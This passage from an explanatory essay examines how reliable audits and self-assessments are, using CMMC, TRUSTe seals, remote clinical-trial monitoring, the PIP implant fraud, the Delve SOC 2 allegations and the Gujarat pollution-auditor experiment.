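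Federal regulations (eCFR) use the same scoring method for Level 2 self-assessments and outside assessments. An outside assessment therefore adds a second judgement by someone with less reason to be generous, though the assessor may still work largely from documents the contractor prepared.

The programme has had trouble growing. According to README, officials estimated in 2021 that about 40,000 companies would need an outside assessment at Level 2. The Cyber AB counts just over 110 authorised assessor organisations. If each company needs an assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete about 120 a year. Together they have issued only about 2,000 certificates since early 2025. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not documented how it would cope if there weren't enough assessors.

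Cost gave the department a reason to suspend the outside assessments. Phase 1, which requires only self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have added outside assessments a year later, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. But on 13 July 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the programme. The National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that the suspension put all later milestones "in abeyance until further notice".

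According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, the programme remains in Phase 1, with self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Phase 2 was still on hold when a House subcommittee discussed it at a hearing on 18 November. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported that the head of a five-person company told the hearing it would cost just under $200,000 to prepare for an outside assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. He wanted the Pentagon to keep the standard but label its sensitive information more carefully, so that fewer companies would have to meet it.

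The Cyber AB objects that self-assessment has already failed, despite the threat of the False Claims Act. It also points out that about 80% of the assessor organisations are small businesses that met the same 110 requirements. This shows that small companies can comply, but an assessor organisation that expects to earn its money back from certification has more reason to pay than a machine shop with one defence contract.

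### The price of a false score

While the outside assessments are on hold, the main deterrent to overstating compliance is the risk of a lawsuit. The lawyers Ramish and Prince argue that this risk may grow during the suspension, because contractors must affirm their self-assessed status to stay eligible for covered contracts and could be liable if they overstate it.

Settlements have also become larger. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace would pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calls it the department's largest cybersecurity settlement under the False Claims Act. The allegations included missing security plans and failing to carry out and submit required assessments. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense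 Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not allege a cyberattack or data breach. A contractor can therefore owe millions for false claims about its security even without a breach.

Whether this deters a contractor depends on its chance of getting caught. If honest compliance costs C, a false score costs L when it comes to light, and the chance of that is p, then lying is cheaper whenever

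p × L < C

If C is $200,000, the five-person company's figure, and L is $4.6 million, MORSECORP's figure, lying is cheaper when the chance of getting caught is below about 4%. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the two companies are very different, but the share of contractors checked was far below it. The Pentagon's assessors reached 220 contractors in three years, out of about 80,000 that held the more sensitive information, or about 0.3%.

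Employees expose some of the false statements that outside checks miss. Both the MORSECORP and ILC cases began with a whistleblower, who doesn't have to arrange a visit and may already know which requirements the company hasn't met. The Act encourages whistleblowers to come forward by giving them a share of any money recovered. It also treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself simply by never hiring a consultant to check its compliance. The threat of a lawsuit will do little to prevent honest mistakes.

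### Privacy seals

A privacy seal issued by an outside firm can still rest largely on the company's own statements. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about their privacy practices, and it told the public that it rechecked certified companies every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Visitors were relying on a check that hadn't happened, though a skipped check doesn't show that the website had broken its promises.

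In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had the TRUSTe seal with sites that didn't, among more than half a million popular websites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose software downloaded programs from websites to check for spyware and signed up with fresh email addresses to see which sites led to spam. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the uncertified ones.

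The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 without the seal and 17.5 to 1 with it. Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so the seal was evidence against the site. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection: a seal that is easy to get appeals most to sites that visitors would otherwise distrust, while a famous retailer hardly needs one. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

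SiteAdvisor looked for spyware and spam, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices, so a site could have followed its privacy policy and still failed Edelman's test. Nearly 95% of the certified sites passed. But certified sites were no safer than average, although most visitors would have taken the seal to mean that they were.

### Companies that report their own violations

Self-reporting looks much better when companies use it to admit faults. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, examined whether companies that disclosed violations this way were really policing themselves or only seeking goodwill.

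One study found that regulators shifted inspections away from companies that disclosed violations. Those companies later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, which suggests that the lighter treatment was justified.

Because the companies chose to disclose, the study can't easily show that disclosing made them improve. But a regulator deciding where to send its inspectors only needs to know that companies that disclose tend to improve, whether or not disclosure is the cause.

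This is consistent with Edelman. An untrustworthy website gains from displaying a seal, while a polluter that admits a violation draws attention to itself and promises a fix that an inspector can later check. A defence contractor that reports a score of −12 is more believable than one that reports 104 for much the same reason. The agency's offer of lower penalties makes an admission slightly weaker evidence, because a company that expects an inspection soon may confess just to save money.

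### When to believe an unaudited statement

Suppose the payroll company sends the hospital a signed statement instead of a certificate. The hospital learns almost nothing from a statement that the company follows good security practice, because almost any company would sign it. Falsely claiming that it closed every departing employee's account within thirty days last year would be riskier, because a single former employee who can still log in could prove the claim wrong. MORSECORP's score of 104 was likewise easier to check than a vague promise of "adequate security", because the consultant could compare it with another score.

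As before, suppose that 80% of companies comply. If every compliant company signs the statement and so do 90% of the others, a signature raises the hospital's confidence only to about 82%. If the claim is specific and lying is risky enough that only 30% of non-compliant companies sign, the hospital's confidence rises to about 93%. That is higher than the 88% it would get from a certification body that passes half of the non-compliant companies.

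The hospital can't sue under the False Claims Act, which protects the government's money. It can write the thirty-day claim into its contract, with a right to inspect the account records without notice and a payment if the claim proves false. Lawmakers have begun to set similar rules for AI developers, such as California's SB 53, which prohibits them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither approach does much when a company sincerely believes its own inaccurate list of accounts, so the hospital still has a reason to use its right to inspect.

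## What do auditors miss when the company prepares the evidence?

The hospital could use its right to inspect by sending someone to the payroll company, or it could ask for a video call and avoid the travel costs. The choice depends on how much more an inspector finds on site. Researchers could study this during the pandemic, when people who had always inspected in person no longer could.

### One hospital, on site and then remotely

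The closest comparison comes from clinical trials. A company that tests a drug at a hospital sends monitors to check that patients consented, that staff followed the trial's plan and that the reported data match the patients' records. In 2020 monitors checked trials at Beijing Cancer Hospital through a remote system. *Minimizing the Impact of the COVID-19 Epidemic on Oncology Clinical Trials* compares their findings with those of on-site monitors, who covered 1,120 participants in the same period of 2019.

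By the end of July 2020, 176 monitors had used the system to check 1,318 participants in 228 trials. They logged 3,820 problems, or about 2.9 per participant. About a quarter of these were errors or gaps in case report forms, which record each participant's data for the company running the trial.

The remote monitors found problems with these forms, patients' other medicines and biological samples at about the same rate as the on-site monitors had. They found significantly fewer problems with original records, informed consent, adverse events and the trial drugs. The study doesn't show whether they missed some or there were fewer to find, because nobody checked the same records both remotely and on site, and 2020 was an unusual year to run a trial.

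The pattern gives some support to the idea that the remote monitors missed some problems. Monitors checking consent would like to hold the signed form, and those checking the drug supply would like to count the boxes, whereas a data form looks the same on any screen. But biological samples are physical objects too, and the remote monitors did no worse with those.

In a better test, one auditor would visit a company while another examined it remotely, and neither would see the other's findings until both had finished. Suppose the visitor finds 20 faults, the remote auditor finds 15, and 12 faults appear on both lists. The visitor has caught 12 of the remote auditor's 15, or 80%. The remote auditor has caught 12 of the visitor's 20, or 60%. If the two find faults independently, the total number of faults is about

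20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The two auditors have found 23 faults between them, so they have probably both missed about two. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The method misses fish that never go near a net. It would also miss faults that the company hides from both auditors, so the formula could give 25 when the true total is 40.

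### Why findings per audit can mislead

Even when no faults are hidden, the number of findings depends heavily on who counts them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had 49 clinical-trial inspections in common from 2009 to 2015, according to *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings*.

| What the agencies inspected | Inspections | FDA findings per inspection | EMA findings per inspection |
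|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical investigators, who run trials at hospitals and clinics | 26 | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| Trial sponsors and contract research companies | 23 | 7.2 | 13.0 |

The EMA recorded almost twice as many findings as the FDA in the same places, years before the pandemic forced inspectors to work remotely. So if one team's remote audits produce half as many findings as another team's visits, the difference may come from the teams' habits rather than from working remotely.

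The choice of companies can also distort the comparison, because certification bodies tend to reserve remote audits for their safer clients. Suppose low-risk clients have two faults each and high-risk clients have six. If remote auditors find 90% of the faults at low-risk clients and visiting auditors find 50% at high-risk clients, remote audits average 1.8 findings and visits average 3. The higher count makes the visits look more thorough, even though they miss a far larger share of the faults.

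A remote review can also mean that a later visit finds fewer problems, because the company fixes what the reviewer noticed. *A centralized hybrid model for regulatory inspection readiness* describes a system for inspecting radiation oncology clinics in which the inspector reads each site's records about 14 days before visiting. If records are missing or unclear, the inspector emails the site's physicist, who corrects them before the visit.

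This system is probably good for patients, since clinics end up with better records and the inspector can spend the visit on things that need to be seen in person. But if someone later counts only the faults found during the visit, the sites will look better run than they were two weeks earlier. The payroll company could use the same two weeks to write up its missing access reviews. An auditor who wants to know how a company normally works should therefore record what was missing at first, even if the company has since supplied it.

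### The FDA's remote assessments

When the pandemic limited travel, the FDA used remote regulatory assessments to check the reliability of clinical-trial data in applications to sell new drugs. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* covers 2,836 routine inspections. The agency had particular trouble inspecting outside the United States. It ranked inspections by importance to public health, and both its inspections and its remote assessments supported more priority applications during the pandemic. So the FDA, unlike the certification bodies, doesn't seem to have reserved remote work for easy cases.

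The FDA classified 81.2% of the inspections as needing no action and 18.5% as needing only voluntary action by the site, which leaves about 0.3% for the most serious category. The mix stayed much the same during the pandemic. These figures offer limited reassurance about remote work because they classify inspections and don't show what inspectors would have found in person at the sites they assessed remotely.

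The classifications also involve some judgement. During the pandemic, reviewers more often changed a recommendation from voluntary action to no action. The study suggests they may have been allowing for departures from trial plans that Covid had made unavoidable. This may have been fair to the hospitals, but it makes a steady mix of outcomes weaker evidence that nothing had changed.

The FDA has kept using remote assessments. Its final guidance, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025), describes them as examinations of a company or its records that staff carry out entirely from elsewhere. They supplement inspections but don't legally count as inspections. Some are mandatory because the law lets the agency demand certain records. Others, such as a live video tour of a factory, are voluntary, and if a company declines one, the agency can send an inspector instead.

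### What remote review does well

In *Conduct of remote inspections*, a 2021 interview, an inspector says that remote inspections run much like on-site ones once inspectors have access to staff, data and documents, except for the "*ad hoc* face-to-face interactions". The inspector reports no significant trouble getting access, but suspects that many people were working behind the scenes to provide it.

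The people who prepare the evidence behind the scenes save the inspector hours of hunting for files, but they also decide which file she opens first. In an office, she might ask the person at the next desk how he closes the account of someone who has left the company, whereas on a scheduled call she speaks to whoever the company has invited.

A remote auditor may do better than a visitor with long sets of records, though. If the payroll company gives her access to its account system, she can compare the full list of former employees with the list of closed accounts, repeat the comparison the next day and ask a database specialist in another country to check it. A visitor with one afternoon might read 20 records. In the radiation oncology system, the remote review took the inspector about one to two hours per site.

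A sensible auditor would therefore analyse the records remotely and visit to check whatever she can't see on a screen. This still assumes that a visit shows her what normally happens at the company, and one French manufacturer took steps to prevent this.

### Eight visits to a breast implant factory

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants in the south of France and sold them around the world. In 2010 the French medical regulator found that PIP had been using industrial silicone in place of the approved gel. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the company's auditors. In 2013 a court in Marseille convicted him of aggravated fraud.

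The auditors came from TÜV Rheinland, a German "notified body", which is the EU's legal term for a certification body that assesses medical devices. TÜV Rheinland examined the design file for the implants and audited PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the design.

According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

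*The management of good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections* lists five things that inspectors of drug factories commonly review: premises, procedures, processes, people and products. A company that expects visitors can prepare all five. For example, it can remove drums that don't belong in the storeroom and choose who answers questions. Even the product review, as the article describes it, relies on the company's own evidence of quality.

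The auditors visited PIP's site, but they still saw what PIP had prepared. Passing the eighth audit added little evidence beyond passing the first, because PIP could hide the silicone the same way each time.

### What the court required of TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its auditors would have discovered the unapproved silicone if they had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In case C-219/15, the German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required notified bodies to do.

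The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the purpose of a notified body's work was to protect patients, but that national law would decide whether a patient could claim damages when the body failed in its duties.

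The problem with this rule is that the checks most likely to produce evidence against a manufacturer become compulsory only once there is some evidence. If a company hides its faults well, its auditor may never have a reason to start looking. The rule works better when outsiders provide the first hint, such as a surgeon's report that implants keep rupturing or a warning published by another regulator. In 2000 the FDA inspected PIP's factory and sent the company a warning letter, but it concerned PIP's saline implants, not its silicone ones.

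The court's position has some merit. The directive gave notified bodies the power to make unannounced visits but did not generally require them, and imposing that duty afterwards would have held TÜV Rheinland to a rule it couldn't have known. National courts then disagreed about liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, while the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards women with the implants.

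### Surprise visits and the weight of the gel

EU lawmakers have since made unannounced audits compulsory. The European Commission first recommended them in 2013, at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires notified bodies to carry them out at random at least once every five years and to keep the timing secret from the manufacturer. The auditors must also test a sample of devices from finished products or the production line. A manufacturer would now face at least two unannounced audits over ten years, the period in which TÜV Rheinland made its eight announced visits.

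A surprise visit makes it harder to hide the wrong material, but a factory may still keep its auditors waiting in reception while somebody moves a drum of it, or may have used it up the week before. Testing an implant is more reliable, provided that the auditor picks it, because the industrial silicone was inside the implants PIP sold.

For the riskiest devices, the regulation adds a check close to Schmitt's argument. Where appropriate, auditors must compare the quantity of essential materials the company bought or made with the number of finished devices.

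The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a company sells 100,000 implants in a year, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs

100,000 × 0.3 kg = 30,000 kg

of approved gel, plus some for waste. If its invoices show that it bought only 12,000 kg, then 18,000 kg of whatever is inside the implants came from somewhere else. To hide this, the company would have to forge invoices or lie about its sales. The auditor could then write to the gel supplier, which has its own copy of the accounts, or compare the sales figure with what hospitals and distributors bought.

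In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly by giving notified bodies more room to replace on-site audits with remote ones. An auditor can still compare quantities remotely, as long as outsiders confirm the figures. But the change could weaken the other checks, because an auditor can't take an implant off the production line over video.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

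The third case involves software companies, which may have no product to weigh. American companies that handle customers' data often use a SOC 2 report to prove their security. It serves much the same purpose as the payroll company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Oliver explains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that a licensed firm of certified public accountants must do the work under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

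A Type I report covers the design of a company's security controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, such as three months. The reader can usually see who is responsible for each part.

| Part of the report | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|
| Overall opinion | Auditor |
| Management's statement that the report is accurate | Audited company |
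| Description of the company's systems and security | Audited company |
| List of controls | Audited company, often with outside help |
| Tests of the controls, and their results | Auditor |
| Other information | Audited company |

A reader learns quite a lot from the parts of the report that the company writes, but the assurance comes from the auditor's opinion and tests. Even a properly prepared report has limits. Jeff Brown points out in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that a Type II report does not guarantee security. In it, the auditor attests that certain controls worked during a limited period.

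### The 494 draft reports

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar audits. In December 2025, several hundred of its customers received an anonymous email saying that Delve had exposed their draft audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of those customers published a long analysis of the files. The analysis, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence.

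DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files. The same awkward sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" appeared in 493 of them, and the same grammatical error appeared in 492. These sentences came from the description of each company's systems, so they don't prove much about the auditors. Many companies copy their security policies from templates, and Delve has since defended its policy templates as standard in its industry.

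The auditor's tests are harder to explain. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver found identical test procedures and conclusions in all of them. Every report stated, for example, that there had been no security incidents or significant staff changes, and that the auditor couldn't test how the company deletes a departing customer's data because no customer had left.

Each of these might well be true of one small start-up. To believe all 259, one has to multiply. If 99% of Delve's clients really had kept every customer during the period, and their luck was independent, the chance that all 259 did so would be

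0.99^259 ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. If the true share were 95%, the chance would be less than two in a million. And this is for customers alone, before counting the incidents and the changes in staff.

One control was that the company maintained cybersecurity insurance. The reports stated that the auditor couldn't test this control because no cyber incidents had occurred, but an auditor can check for insurance without an incident by reading the policy.

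None of this quite proves fraud. The files were drafts, and a template with default answers would produce 259 identical drafts even if an honest auditor later rewrote every answer. The important question is whether the auditors changed anything before signing. DeepDelver reports being told that Delve had made this defence to a client, and replies that the final reports on customers' websites match the drafts. The post compares the two versions for two companies, and the main difference was an added digital signature.

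DeepDelver also describes drafts that contained an auditor's verdict and test results before the client had supplied its signature, its description of itself or its network diagram. Others included an auditor's opinion even though somebody had typed nonsense such as "sdf" as the company's name. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number beneath the opinion. This is strong evidence that software generated the drafts, including their conclusions, but weaker evidence about what the auditors did afterwards.

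The best evidence of what the auditors checked would be their firms' working papers. An auditor who tested 259 companies should have notes for each one showing which records she looked at and when. Neither the leaked drafts nor Delve's replies contain such notes.

DeepDelver is anonymous, angry and hardly neutral. The writer admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. This admission doesn't flatter the writer, which makes some of the story more believable. It also shows that the audited company, as well as its software supplier, was willing to let false statements pass.

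### Delve's answer and what has happened since

In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the first anonymous message "falsified" and assured them that their reports were valid. But he confirmed that human error had made public a document containing links to draft audit reports.

Kaushik gave a fuller answer in a video and a blog post, which Hindustan Times covered in *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. He said the evidence pointed to a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and taken internal data. The company said the posts accusing it mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots and ignored more than 600 automated tests. He apologised for Delve growing too fast and falling short of its own standard, and offered all customers free new audits and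 penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system.

A company with sound reports might also offer new audits to keep worried customers, so the offer isn't an admission. Even if the data was stolen, the theft wouldn't explain why 259 reports have the same test results. Delve also disputed a claim that it steered most clients to a few audit firms. According to IANS, Delve answered that customers can choose their auditors and that firms in its network are widely used.

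Several organisations have since reacted to the allegations without establishing whether they are true. Hindustan Times reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action that accuses the recruiting company Mercor, Delve and another supplier of negligently failing to protect workers' personal data. Even if the workers won, the case wouldn't show who wrote the audit reports, because their claim is about a data breach.

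The AICPA has responded to the wider problem through the peer review system it oversees, in which accountants check the quality of other accounting firms' work. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) reports that some firms rely too heavily on outside SOC platforms, and that a reviewer who reads a single SOC 2 file often can't detect this. The article doesn't name Delve.

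When the risk looks high, for example because a firm finishes its audits implausibly fast, the reviewer may now pick several files from different partners, often about five. She compares them with one another and with files from earlier years, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If she concludes the firm hasn't followed professional standards, she will probably classify the audits as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or let an outsider review its completed work.

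A random sample of five reports is enough to catch a firm that copies nearly all its reports. It is less useful if the firm copies only some, because the reviewer needs at least two copies in her sample to notice the repetition. If half of the firm's reports share the same text, the chance of drawing at least two is about 81%. If a fifth do, the chance is about 26%.

### Which check would have exposed each problem?

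The clinical trials, PIP and Delve need different checks. In the table, the trials column covers faults that remote monitors may have missed, and the Delve column assumes for the sake of argument that DeepDelver is right.

| Check | Clinical trials | PIP | Delve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise visit | Could show how staff really handle consent forms and drugs | Could find industrial silicone before staff hid it | Would show little, since most of the evidence is on computers |
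| Product test | Little use for faults in records | Would reveal the wrong silicone, if the auditor picked the implant | Could reveal weak security, but not who wrote the report |
| Purchase records | Could show whether deliveries match doses given and stock left | Could show that PIP had bought too little approved gel | Could show that a client never bought software it claims to use |
| Comparison across clients or sites | Could pick out a hospital that reports unusually few adverse events | Little use | Would reveal identical tests and results |

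No single check works well in every case. A surprise visit would have been a serious threat to PIP because it had silicone to hide, but a software start-up has no comparable physical evidence. An unannounced auditor might catch an employee with an unencrypted laptop, which would be a real fault, but wouldn't learn that hundreds of other companies had the same audit report.

Purchase records look the most widely useful, partly because the supplier has a copy that the audited company can't alter. But they can still mislead. DeepDelver's employer paid for a penetration test as part of its package and says it got only an automated scan. An auditor who saw the invoice might have concluded that the test took place. To check, she would have needed the tester's report or a conversation with the tester.

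Comparing reports would probably have been the quickest way to expose Delve's drafts, and it would not have required visiting any of the companies. But each client sees only its own report, which may look reasonable. The audit firm and the software supplier see all the reports, but they would be the ones at fault. The comparison would therefore have to come from peer reviewers or large customers who hold more than one report.

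A hospital with 50 software suppliers may already have a dozen SOC 2 reports. It could group them by audit firm and compare the test results in an afternoon. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written for companies that rely on such reports, suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens of organisations should make readers curious rather than reassure them. It also tells them to ask who performed the audit and what the report covers.

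Customers can learn more by asking for the evidence behind a single claim. According to DeepDelver, quite a few large customers never opened the company's SOC 2 report. Others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the company could not answer them honestly. It lost several deals as a result, although it had passed its audit.

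## Does it matter that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who accepts a doubtful file may be careless or short of time. She may also know that the company she is auditing is her employer's customer.

### How the conflict works

The payroll company asks three certification bodies for quotes. It compares their prices and can ask other companies which auditors are difficult. It then picks a certification body and pays the fee. If the auditor records six nonconformities this year, the company can move to a competitor next year.

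Some auditors have also sold consulting to the companies they audited. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from selling consultancy on management systems, but financial auditors long had more freedom. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

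An auditor tempted to be lenient faces much the same calculation as a contractor tempted to overstate its score. As before, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the cost. If the client is worth V in future profit, and being strict raises the chance of losing it by q, leniency pays whenever

p × L < q × V

If a client is worth $30,000 to the auditor and strictness adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing it, strictness costs the auditor $6,000 on average. If leniency has a 1% chance of being discovered, discovery has to cost the auditor more than $600,000 for strictness to be more profitable. Consulting fees make the problem worse by making the client worth more.

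Letting companies choose their auditor can do harm even if no auditor thinks this way. Suppose three honest auditors pass 10%, 30% and 50% of non-compliant companies because they differ in how much evidence they ask for. With random assignment, 30% of non-compliant companies would pass on average. If those companies all picked the most lenient auditor, 50% would pass. In the earlier example, where 80% of companies comply and 95% of those pass, that increase would lower the chance that a certified company complies from about 93% to 88%.

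An auditor's leniency is hard to detect when the company supplies the evidence. If a payroll company sends 20 tidy account records and the auditor asks for no others, a reviewer who later opens the audit file will find only good records and a conclusion that follows from them. To detect the leniency, the reviewer would need other records, which may exist only on the company's servers. Pollution is easier to check, because a second person can measure emissions from the same chimney.

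### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, take readings, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the board, in which plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

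Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the existing audits were unreliable. Plants in the old system that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. At prices that low, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements, which would explain why the audits were unreliable.

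The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Plant chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| Payment in year one | Plant pays a fee it has negotiated | Central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
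| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From year two, pay depends on accuracy |

The repeat visits, called back-checks, measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. If an auditor invented the readings at ten plants, and each plant had a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one invention would meet a back-check was

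1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

or about 89%.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted each back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they varied. They then averaged the results across pollutants. In year two, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

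Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Auditors who invented readings had reason to choose ones just below the limit, because these kept the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously clean.

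The pattern held across all the pollutants, though less dramatically.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. If we assume for simplicity that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it, about 65% of the readings that broke the limit passed under the old system and about 14% under the new one. The likelihood ratio of a passing report rose from about 1.5 to about 7. An official who believed a report that a pollutant was within the limit would have been right about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one.

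Plants in both groups knew their audit dates and could have cleaned up for the day, so some of the 29 points may reflect real but temporary cleanliness. That can't explain most of the improvement, because plants in the new system had the same warning.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants in the new system had cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, gives the fall as 28%. The cuts were mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

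The way the board enforced its limits probably explains this. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure notice or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. More accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour at plants that had reason to fear the board's response.

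### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not supervised could keep the extra money or take a bribe. With back-checks alone, auditors hoping for another contract would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And a randomly assigned auditor still couldn't afford to take proper readings if the fee were too low.

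Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution under that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of year two, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but it was not randomly assigned. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants in the old system after a recent back-check at one of their clients.

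The experiment rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants they hadn't chosen. These firms were a good deal more impartial when their incentives changed, although some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

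The old system was also unusually bad, which left a lot of room for improvement. An auditor who reads the payroll company's files, even generously, does better than one who never takes a measurement. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers concede that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted much of the new system in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. So the plants still pay for their audits, but they no longer choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

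India's national government did less to change how auditors are paid. It issued its Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign auditors at random and bar those who have advised the project or have a financial interest in it. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules leave fees to any guidelines the government may issue. If those guidelines let plants negotiate the fee, auditors may again save money by skipping the readings.

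### Who finds fewer violations in factories?

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check for child labour, blocked fire exits and other violations at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares audits of the same factory with one another, so that differences between dangerous and safe factories don't distort the results.

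Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. The analysis took account of whether an audit was the factory's second, third or later one, so improvement between audits probably doesn't explain the difference. The returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or she may look only where she found problems last time. A certification body can deal with both by sending someone else. Gujarat's old rules already stopped an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, so rotation isn't enough by itself.

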